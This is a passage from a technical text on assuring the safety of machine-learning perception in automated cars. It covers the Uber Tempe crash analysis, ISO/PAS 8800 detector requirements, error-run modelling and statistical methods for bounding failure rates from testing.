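*A* stands for the assumptions about the operating domain, *M(i)* for the system's output on input *i*, and *G* for the guarantees that the output must meet. For a pedestrian detector, the guarantees might specify the distance at which it must detect people, how much of a person may be hidden, and how many frames in a row it may get wrong. Engineers cannot check every input, so they must infer from several kinds of evidence that the contract holds often enough.

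Forward analysis then resembles failure modes and effects analysis, an established method in which engineers work out how a part can fail and what would follow. For a learned model, they take each type of error, determine whether it could lead to harm, and list its possible causes. They then record the countermeasures for each cause and a way to measure how well each countermeasure works.

Burton traced the weaknesses of a pedestrian detector to their causes. The detector may miss people because it generalises poorly from its training data. Before release, developers can balance the training set and measure how much of the operating domain it covers. During use, the car can compare the detector's output with data from other sensors, and developers can measure the share of misses that this comparison catches. A detector may also report pedestrians who are not there because it has learned a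 shortcut, and plausibility checks may help with this. When poor generalisation leads to a wrong classification, however, Burton's table lists no countermeasure during use, so preventing this error depends on the training.

The analysis can also guide design choices. Missed pedestrians are often more dangerous than false detections and harder to catch afterwards. Burton therefore suggested that developers might accept some extra false detections to reduce misses. Developers who compared models only by overall accuracy would have no reason to make that trade.

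### Backward analysis of the Tempe crash

In a backward analysis, engineers start with an accident or a failed test and look for what made each step possible. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good example because investigators published a detailed record. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat.

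The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its data show how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
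| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The car hit her at 39 mph without emergency braking, partly because of its braking rules. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's final report. In an emergency, the software held back any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound a warning and slow the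 car gradually.

By then the car was too close to stop. The design capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, which the car covers in just over two seconds at that speed. But the radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. That left enough room to stop, so the analyst has to look at what the software did with the detection.

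Every time the classification changed, the software disregarded Herzberg's earlier positions when predicting her path and used a typical goal for the new class instead. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object, which had no goal, would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software alternately predicted that she would stand still and that she would move along the next lane. It did not treat a stationary object as an obstacle unless the object was directly in the car's path.

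A correct classification might not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). In ISO's terms, this omission was a specification insufficiency, while the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. Better training might have stabilised the classification, but it would not have added a rule for jaywalking pedestrians.

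Uber could have interrupted the chain of events by keeping the position history, allowing for pedestrians anywhere on the road, or letting the car brake to soften an unavoidable collision. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence about how the software would handle other situations, because it is Uber's own assessment and concerns the accident that prompted the revision.

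The NTSB named a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. An analyst who examined only the classification software would have missed both the operator's inattention and these problems at Uber.

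### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, includes people from the start. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe its main steps in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Analysts first model the controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and surroundings. They look for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or not at all, and turn each one into a constraint on the system. They then work out scenarios in which the system could violate that constraint.

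In the Tempe car, the software and the operator could both apply the brakes. It would be an unsafe control action if neither braked while someone was crossing ahead. In one scenario, the software predicts the wrong path while the operator is looking elsewhere. In another, the software delays braking so that the operator can take over, but the operator has not noticed the danger and the warning comes only after the delay. Both scenarios can happen without any component malfunctioning. Analysts could have found both in the design before the crash, as long as they treated the operator as part of the system and not as a guarantee against its errors.

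Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example of a hazard that developers can miss if they consider only faults. Under ISO 26262, developers rate risks by how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Low-risk functions get the label QM, for quality management, and Abbaspour and colleagues warn that some people wrongly take this to mean that a function cannot affect safety.

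Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly concludes that a road is suitable, the feature may switch on and the driver may let go while the car still needs steering. The researchers rated this function QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But when they looked for functional insufficiencies, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. They traced it to a possible learning problem in the model and added a requirement that the car use diverse sensing methods to confirm it is inside its operating domain. They assumed, rather than measured, that the remaining risk was too high, so the example doesn't show how common such oversights are.

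### From a missed stop sign to requirements on a model

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they need a requirement that the people training the model can use. Richard Hawkins of the University of York worked through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). He had earlier led work on a similar method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in which developers build an assurance case in stages, from the scope and safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment.

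In Hawkins's example, a car has to recognise stop signs. The engineers decide how many missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles, then divide that by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. With invented figures, a limit of 0.001 misses and 100 signs would allow one miss in 100,000 signs.

The camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, so the model does not have to detect it in every frame. The engineers work out how many detections the decision software needs from the frame rate and the software's rules for combining frames. They set the detection distance from the car's maximum speed and its worst braking on a poor road, with enough room for a comfortable stop. The model must therefore detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 percent of the frames in which a sign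 is within 80 metres. A car braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared can stop in 80 metres from about 49 mph.

Where there is no sign, the model must also correctly report none in more than 99 percent of frames, because a car that stops for a sign that does not exist may be hit from behind. At 30 frames per second, this still allows a false detection about every three seconds, so the decision software has to wait for the same detection in several frames. The model must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, or the car might brake for a sign that applies only to drivers on another road, such as a motorway exit.

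Hawkins combined these three requirements into one for the training team, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well the boxes it draws overlap with the true ones. Engineers have to justify this step carefully, because a good result on one part of the score can make up for a bad result on another. Overlap is also measured in the image, where an error of a few pixels means a larger real distance for a faraway sign than for a near one. Hawkins therefore wanted engineers to calculate real distances from the video and show that a model that reaches the required score also meets the 1.2-metre limit.

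The model must reach 0.90 in various levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are partly hidden or damaged. This leads to requirements on the data. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain, so the team removes signs that do not apply there. The team also finds that too few images show heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Without a requirement that covers heavy rain, the team might not have noticed this gap until the car was driving in those conditions.

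People who did not develop the model then assemble a separate set of images for verification. Fog is especially difficult for the car's camera, so they add more and more artificial haze to find the point where the model fails its requirement. The chosen model keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers have to record such limits as known insufficiencies, together with the conditions in which they occur, and report them to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can allow driving only up to a certain level of fog, make the car go into a safe state when the software that prepares the images rejects them, or send the model back for more training. Setting a fog limit still requires finding out what visibility on a real road corresponds to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins's example covers only one round of a process that developers would normally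 repeat many times.

### Runs of errors

If engineers apply the 95 percent requirement to all signs together, a detector that always misses the same one sign in 20 and always recognises the others would pass. Czarnecki and Kuwajima addressed this problem in their work on patterns of error over time. Their model, STEAM, adds hazardous sequences of errors to ISO's chain from insufficiency to harm. Their method, MoSAFE, identifies those sequences by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour.

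In one example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The planned braking, a gentle 1 metre per second squared, would stop the car 5 metres short in 15 seconds, or 150 steps of a tenth of a second. Whenever the software fails to detect the vehicle, the car stops braking and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, up to its original speed. When the software detects the vehicle again, the car brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 metres per second squared.

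The shortest interruption that can cause a collision follows from the equations of motion. Let *v* be the speed when the interruption begins and *τ* its length in seconds. The distance to the vehicle ahead is then *v²*/2 + 5. During the interruption the car travels *vτ* + *τ²*/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *τ*, after which a stop at full braking takes another (*v* + *τ*)²/16. The car just touches the vehicle ahead if these distances match:

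*vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5*

Solving for *τ* gives *τ* = (4/3)√(*v²* + 5) − *v*. The minimum is 1.97 seconds, when *v* is about 2.5 metres per second. An interruption is therefore worst near the end, when the car is about 8 metres away and already moving slowly.

Braking interruptions cannot cause a collision if they last for fewer than 19 of the 150 steps in total. Czarnecki and Kuwajima could use the total because, according to a theorem they cite, engineers can always replace several interruptions with a single one that leads to a faster impact. In one of their simulations, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, as did a single, badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds. Interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds could cause a crash in the most severe injury class.

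Analysts next look for errors inside the software that could interrupt the braking. The planner gets its information from a tracker, which links the object detector's detections from frame to frame. If the tracker loses the vehicle ahead, the car stops braking for that step, so the limit of 19 applies to the tracker too. The tracker drops an object only after a set number of consecutive misses, so it can hide some of the detector's errors but never adds any. Fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames are therefore safe for the detector as well, and it could often miss more without causing harm.

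Detectors with the same average error rate can differ in how often they reach this limit. Suppose two detectors each miss the vehicle ahead in 5 percent of frames. The first detector's misses are independent, so it reaches 19 misses in about one approach in 5,000. The second misses every frame for one vehicle in 20 and none for the rest, so it causes a crash in one approach in 20 unless somebody intervenes. In a real car, an unusual-looking vehicle or bad weather would tend to cluster the misses, as with the second detector.

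MoSAFE cannot continue backwards through the detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima can write down exactly how the planner and tracker respond to their inputs, but engineers usually cannot do this for a neural network or read its logic from the weights. Instead, they have to test how often the hazardous pattern occurs in different conditions. The example also assumes that the car reacts instantly and knows its speed and distance perfectly, so the 19-frame limit does not apply directly to a real car.

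### Insufficiencies on public roads

Engineers put much more effort into finding insufficiencies if they expect them to cause more trouble than faults do. Companies that test automated cars on Californian roads must report disengagements, events in which a test car leaves automated mode, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 2,500 of these reports from 2021 and attributes five times as many disengagements to insufficiencies as to faults.

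The ratio is only a rough guide. The companies' reports varied in detail, and the researchers put a report in the fault category only if it clearly described a fault. Vague reports of software bugs may have ended up in other categories and raised the ratio. Disengagements are also not accidents, and a cautious operator may take over when no accident would have happened.

Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests, totaling just over ten hours and showing cars from nine brands. Many of the videos included the car's display, so the researchers could compare the objects and plans it showed with the actual road. They found 71 driving situations with a wrong output. In 62 of these, or 87 percent, they judged that a collision or other hazard could have followed if the driver had not taken over or other road users had behaved differently. The cars showed no sign of internal faults at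 those moments.

The researchers divided the wrong outputs into 16 types in four categories. Errors in the world model include missed objects, ghost objects and wrong predictions of where others will go. Traffic-rule errors include misread signs and failures to give way. Motion-plan errors include unsafe or indecisive paths. In the last category, the car misjudges whether it is within its operating domain, for example by misclassifying the weather. Errors in the world model and the motion plan were the most common in both the reports and the videos, which suggests that better perception alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

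The videos may not be representative, since some came from the companies themselves, which could choose favourable drives. More importantly for the tracing view, Fu and colleagues classified the wrong outputs, not the insufficiencies behind them. They explained that finding root causes takes detailed information about a car's hardware and software, which outsiders don't have. Regulators and independent researchers can therefore count many kinds of failure but usually depend on the developer to explain them. Fu and colleagues also tested whether a car could switch between driving systems when one had an insufficiency, a remedy that doesn't require knowing the cause.

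### Whether the list of causes can be complete

Critics of this approach point out that engineers can never show that they have found every cause. Even the known conditions produce too many combinations to manage. Hawkins's deliberately simplified list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 types of traffic sign, which is more than the 52,000 images in the dataset. Hawkins asked only for the viable combinations, since some cannot occur. But the list also leaves out conditions that nobody thought of, such as a stop sign lying on the back of a lorry, and checking against the list would not reveal them.

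Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommended causal models of both the system and its environment to address gaps in assurance. They argued that such models allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. For example, a model might show how rain, low sun and dirt on the lens each affect a camera image, and how the image affects braking. Engineers can then check that every path from a condition to a hazard has a requirement and a test. Outside experts can also inspect the model and point out what is missing, which is difficult when the designers haven't written down their reasoning.

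This makes completeness a claim about the model, which can itself be incomplete. If the model omits a condition, there will be no path to check for it. Burton and colleagues conceded that some uncertainty will inevitably remain because the system and its surroundings are complex. They claimed only that their proposals "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. Since they did not expect to close it completely, they considered it essential to keep revising the assurance case and to be open about how strong its claims are.

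An incomplete list can still prevent many accidents. People crossing a road away from a crosswalk are a familiar hazard, and a competent forward analysis should have included them. The NTSB faulted Uber for not adequately managing the anticipated risk of its system's limitations. On this evidence, Uber's more urgent problem in 2018 was its failure to deal with foreseeable causes, rather than the difficulty of imagining unforeseeable ones.

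Knowing a cause does not guarantee a remedy. Waymo restricted its cars because of the danger of flood water, but one still got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. If engineers retrain the model instead, they have to repeat much of the analysis for the new version. Burton accepted in a 2022 paper that the safety case for a learned model will need statistical arguments about the failures that remain. Burton thinks engineers should use their knowledge of causes to decide what to test and how far to trust the results.

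## The view that the failure rate must be bounded by testing

Some engineers would judge a learned model mainly by its test results. Licensing authorities approve drivers without knowing how their brains recognise a cyclist, and insurers set premiums largely from claims and crash records. On this view, a learned model is likewise acceptably safe if its failures are rare enough, whether or not anyone can explain them.

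A representative test also covers hazards that nobody has listed. If a test car brakes for a stop sign lying on the back of a lorry, that failure counts in the result even though no engineer had thought of it. The test covers the whole system too, including cases where one part makes up for another's error. A regulator can also count a network's failures without being able to interpret its weights.

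### The acceptance condition

Burton stated what such testing has to establish in terms of his contract, with its assumptions *A*, guarantees *G* and output *M(i)* for each input *i*. Let *P(i)* be the probability that input *i* occurs in use. The system is acceptably safe if

*[sum of P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold] ÷ [sum of P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds] ≥ AC*

In words, the system must keep its guarantees on a large enough share of the inputs expected within its operating domain. *AC* is the required share. Suppose that 94 percent of a car's inputs come from dry roads, 5 percent from rain and 1 percent from snow, which is outside the domain. If the car keeps its guarantees on all the dry inputs and 98 percent of the rainy ones, its share within the domain is (0.94 + 0.049) ÷ 0.99, or about 99.9 percent. The car would pass if *AC* were 99 percent and fail if it were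 99.99 percent.

Nobody knows *P(i)* exactly for road traffic, so developers use the measured failure rate instead, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. This rate depends on the mix of conditions in the tests, as with the detector that missed cars in fog.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose that a system passes *n* independent trials without failing. If its probability of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make the run unlikely, so engineers look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time:

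*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. This confidence level means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, not that the claim has a 95 percent probability of being true.

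*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when the study was published.

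This is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same claim would take about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, if it equalled the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, with about 96 deaths. Bounding the rate of less severe events takes far less driving because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same claim about injuries. But a low injury rate does not establish a low death rate, since different kinds of failure may cause deaths.

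Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before releasing the cars. A commercial fleet can now drive the required distances. Assuming an average of five miles for each of its half a million weekly trips, Waymo's fleet covers 275 million miles in about two years. But this evidence accumulates after release, while members of the public ride in the cars and share the road with them.

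### Evidence from before the test

The 3/*n* bound leaves out what the engineers knew before testing, which Bayesian inference can include. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When a test contains few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and even the standard neutral priors differ. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that one of them, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on failure rates near zero than a flat prior does.

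Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor than a full prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) adapted it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states the lowest failure rate that current technology could reach, and a confidence *θ* that the car already meets a target failure rate *g*, which is lower than the rate *p* that the test has to rule out. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

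For a test without failures, the worst prior places *θ* at *g* and the remaining probability just above *p*. The safe car is then no safer than the goal requires and the unsafe car is barely unsafe, which makes them hardest to tell apart by testing. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds that the car is safe by about *e* raised to the power *n*(*p* − *g*). For 95 percent confidence, the odds must be at least 19 to 1.

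Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and *g* at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident in the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1, so the test only has to multiply them by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles instead of the 275 million Kalra and Paddock required. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

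The saving therefore depends on the 90 percent, which is a bold claim about a car that has not yet been on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the claim could rest on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no learned parts, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would then look at how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. The statistical argument therefore depends partly on knowledge of causes. Even with a strong prior, no amount of driving without a death can support a failure rate below *g*, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one.

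A single death also greatly increases the mileage needed. To show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the 90 percent assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior. The worst prior is now one under which a car that met its goal would be almost incapable of killing anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the question of how likely the software is to run without failure for a given future period, which an operator might ask more directly.

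### Correlated errors

All these figures assume that trials are independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of frames, the rate that Hawkins's requirement allowed for stop signs, and the car has ten frames in which to react. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector sees the pedestrian in either every frame or none, the chance is 5 percent.

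Even a little correlation brings the result much closer to the second figure. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in every frame, perhaps people in dark clothing at night, and misses the others independently in about 4 percent of frames. The average miss rate is still 5 percent, but the detector now misses about one pedestrian in 100 in all ten frames, roughly a hundred billion times as often as it would if all its errors were independent.

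Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collected several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that cause a system to fail often lie close together, and a system that enters such a region may stay there. A first failure may also corrupt the software's internal state, or operating conditions may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

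The *n* in 3/*n* must therefore count independent trials. If 10,000 test frames come from 100 approaches to pedestrians, and all frames within an approach have the same outcome, engineers have only 100 trials. A test with no failures then bounds the failure rate at 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

Salako and Zhao showed that when assessors doubt that test outcomes are independent, those who start with too little confidence may become less confident as the system keeps passing, and a test with a few failures can sometimes be more reassuring than one with none. The likely reason is that a system that fails in long but widely spaced bursts would also produce long runs of success. A few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts.

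Independence matters just as much when engineers combine components. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) described the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They warned of an "approval trap", in which a company builds a car and then finds that it cannot drive enough miles to show that the car is safe. To avoid this, they proposed testing components separately and calculating the failure rate of the whole system.

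In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. With a flat prior, their estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss, and for independent sensors that probability is about

*(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) ÷ 1002² ≈ 0.000011*

Testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so separate testing needs only a hundredth of the data. But if a shared cause, such as dense spray from a lorry, blinds two sensors together in one encounter in 1,000, the failure rate is at least 0.001, about 90 times the calculated figure. Werling and colleagues assumed independence for a first analysis, and their full method includes a separate study of dependent performance.

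Two learned components may fail together because they share a model as well as their surroundings. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of language-model agents over 18,000 missions, with one agent handing its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions on which either one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from another company brought no clear further benefit. A second copy is therefore a poor check on the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend measuring how often the components fail together and certifying only the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements.

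### Failure rates for separate situations

A system can meet Burton's condition and still fail nearly every time in some rare situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) proposed dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, estimating a failure rate for each, and weighting each rate by how often the situation occurs.

They applied it to a widely used type of object detector and a large collection of American driving images. These are some of the results for people:

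| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 35% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 42% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 75% |
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 35% |

The pooled figure is almost identical to the one for clear days and hides the miss rate in fog. The fog estimate is uncertain because it rests on 22 people, and CUBICS reports that uncertainty along with the rate. When the researchers combined the situations into one estimate, the average stayed the same, but its stated uncertainty was 21 times larger than in the pooled version. These are misses in single images, and each labelled person counts equally, including people who are far away or mostly hidden, so a miss rate of 35 percent does not mean a car would hit a third of pedestrians.

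Suppose a car spends 80 percent of its time in clear daylight, 19 percent in rain at night and 1 percent in fog at dawn or dusk. Its overall miss rate is

*0.80 × 35% + 0.19 × 42% + 0.01 × 75% ≈ 37%*

In a foggier region with shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the same detector would miss about 44 percent. This figure holds only if fog in the new region resembles fog in the test images.

Each situation also needs enough data of its own. Even if the detector had found all 22 people in fog, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 13 percent. A bound of 1 percent takes 300 trials without a miss, so reaching it for each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations of conditions would take more than half a million trials. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that many situations in a realistic operating domain would have little data. Failures may also cluster within a situation, for instance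 around people in dark clothing. The overall figure also omits any situation that nobody has defined.

An average can also mix different kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a runtime monitor that can overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were of the more dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. The most cautious assumption for one claim may not be the most cautious for another, as Zhao and colleagues had also warned.

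It is sometimes hard to tell whether a failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what the car would have done without the braking and how other drivers might have reacted, so the answer depends on the simulation.

### Statistical certificates

A measured failure rate can show whether a system is safe enough only after someone sets a limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the failure rate stays below *δ*. An outside body could repeat the test without access to the model's weights.

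When there are several kinds of disturbance, *δ* becomes a budget. Each kind has a weight *ω* for how often it occurs, and the developer has to meet

*ω₁ × P₁ + ω₂ × P₂ + … ≤ δ*

where each *P* is the probability of failure under that disturbance. Suppose the limit for an automatic brake is one failure in a billion. Glare is present 10 percent of the time, a scratched lens 1 percent and sensor noise always. Limits of 2, 10 and 0.7 failures per billion would use up the budget exactly, because 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.

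The sampling tool takes an image that the model classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the model gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tool uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Because the tool starts only from images that the model classifies correctly, developers must count the model's errors on undisturbed images separately.

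The tool is fast because it fits a curve. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its results came within 1 percent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But that agreement is weak evidence that the tool is accurate for a failure rate of one in a billion, which depends on the far end of the curve, where there are hardly any samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the scores follow a bell curve, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region where the model fails badly.

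Hoeffding's inequality also requires an impractical number of samples. To get a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, a developer would need ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion, sampled images. The simpler bound for trials without failure needs 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl chose a limit of one in a billion per hour in their automatic brake example, but they offered the example as a proof of concept and reported no measured failure rate. Such certificates look more realistic for much less demanding limits.

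### Rare failures in simulation

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly every run succeeds. Engineers can instead use importance sampling, which makes dangerous conditions more common in a simulator. They then correct for this by weighting each failure by the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulator.

Suppose fog occurs on 0.1 percent of real trips, and engineers simulate 10,000 trips with fog on half of them. Each failure in fog has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. If the car fails on 50 of the foggy trips and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 100,000. If the engineers had simulated fog at its real frequency, about ten of the 10,000 trips would have been foggy, and they would probably have seen no failures.

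Two related methods help when the engineers don't know which conditions to favour. After each round of simulation, the cross-entropy method shifts the conditions towards those of the runs that came closest to failure. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a car might come within ten metres of a pedestrian in one run in 100, come within two metres in one in 100 of those, and hit the pedestrian in one in 100 of those. The collision rate is then one in a million, but the engineers can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand runs.

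Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combined sampling with proof. In one example, a solver proves that a program behaves correctly on 99.43 percent of its expected inputs. The tool then samples only from the rest, where each run is 176 times as informative. In their experiments, this method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, they tested ordinary programs, whose branches a solver can analyze far more easily than the weights of a large network.

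These methods reduce the number of runs needed but do not make the simulator more realistic. If simulated fog confuses a camera less than real fog does, more runs make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error. Engineers can also favour the wrong condition. If they devote half the runs to fog, a danger from low sun gets half as many runs as it would in an ordinary sample. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) found that neither testing on selected scenarios nor driving ordinary miles is always better, and called for explicit rules on when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk.

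### Bounds from the training data

Statisticians can also bound a model's error from its performance on the training examples. Such a generalisation-error bound usually has the form

*true error ≤ training error + margin*

The margin has to allow for the fact that the training program chose the model because it did well on those examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one fixed model's true error exceeds its measured error by more than *t* on *n* examples is at most *e* to the power −2*nt*². If the program can choose among *N* models, the chance that this happens for any of them is at most *N* times as large. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for *t* gives

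*t = √[(ln N + 3) ÷ 2n]*

A model with *k* weights of 32 bits each can take 2³²ᵏ forms, so ln *N* is about 22*k*. With 46 weights and 14,199 examples, the size of the pneumonia dataset, the margin is 19 percentage points. With 10 million weights and a million examples, it is over 1,000 percentage points, which is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100 percent. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every setting of the weights, including those that only memorise the examples, while training tends to find settings that do much better.

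Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using such bounds in conventional hazard analysis. They acknowledged that the classical versions fail for deep networks. A newer bound based on compressing the network was still wrong by orders of magnitude, but it ranked models in roughly the right order. They therefore thought bounds of this kind might help engineers choose between models. A separate test set usually gives a much better bound on a finished model's error. Engineers finalize the model before testing it, so *N* is 1 and the number of weights no longer affects the bound. But both methods assume that the mix of cases in use will match the mix in the data.

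### New conditions and new software

That assumption is the most serious weakness of the testing view, because the mix of future situations is unknown. Developers can respond by estimating the failure rate for each situation separately, recording how often each one occurs in use and keeping the operating domain narrow. They can also expand use in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes Bishop and colleagues' confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet drives first and each accident-free period justifies somewhat more driving. A million safe miles are fairly good evidence about the next 100,000, even if they are poor evidence about the next billion. Expanding in stages limits the harm from a wrong estimate but cannot reveal situations the fleet has not yet encountered, and estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen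 requires further assumptions.

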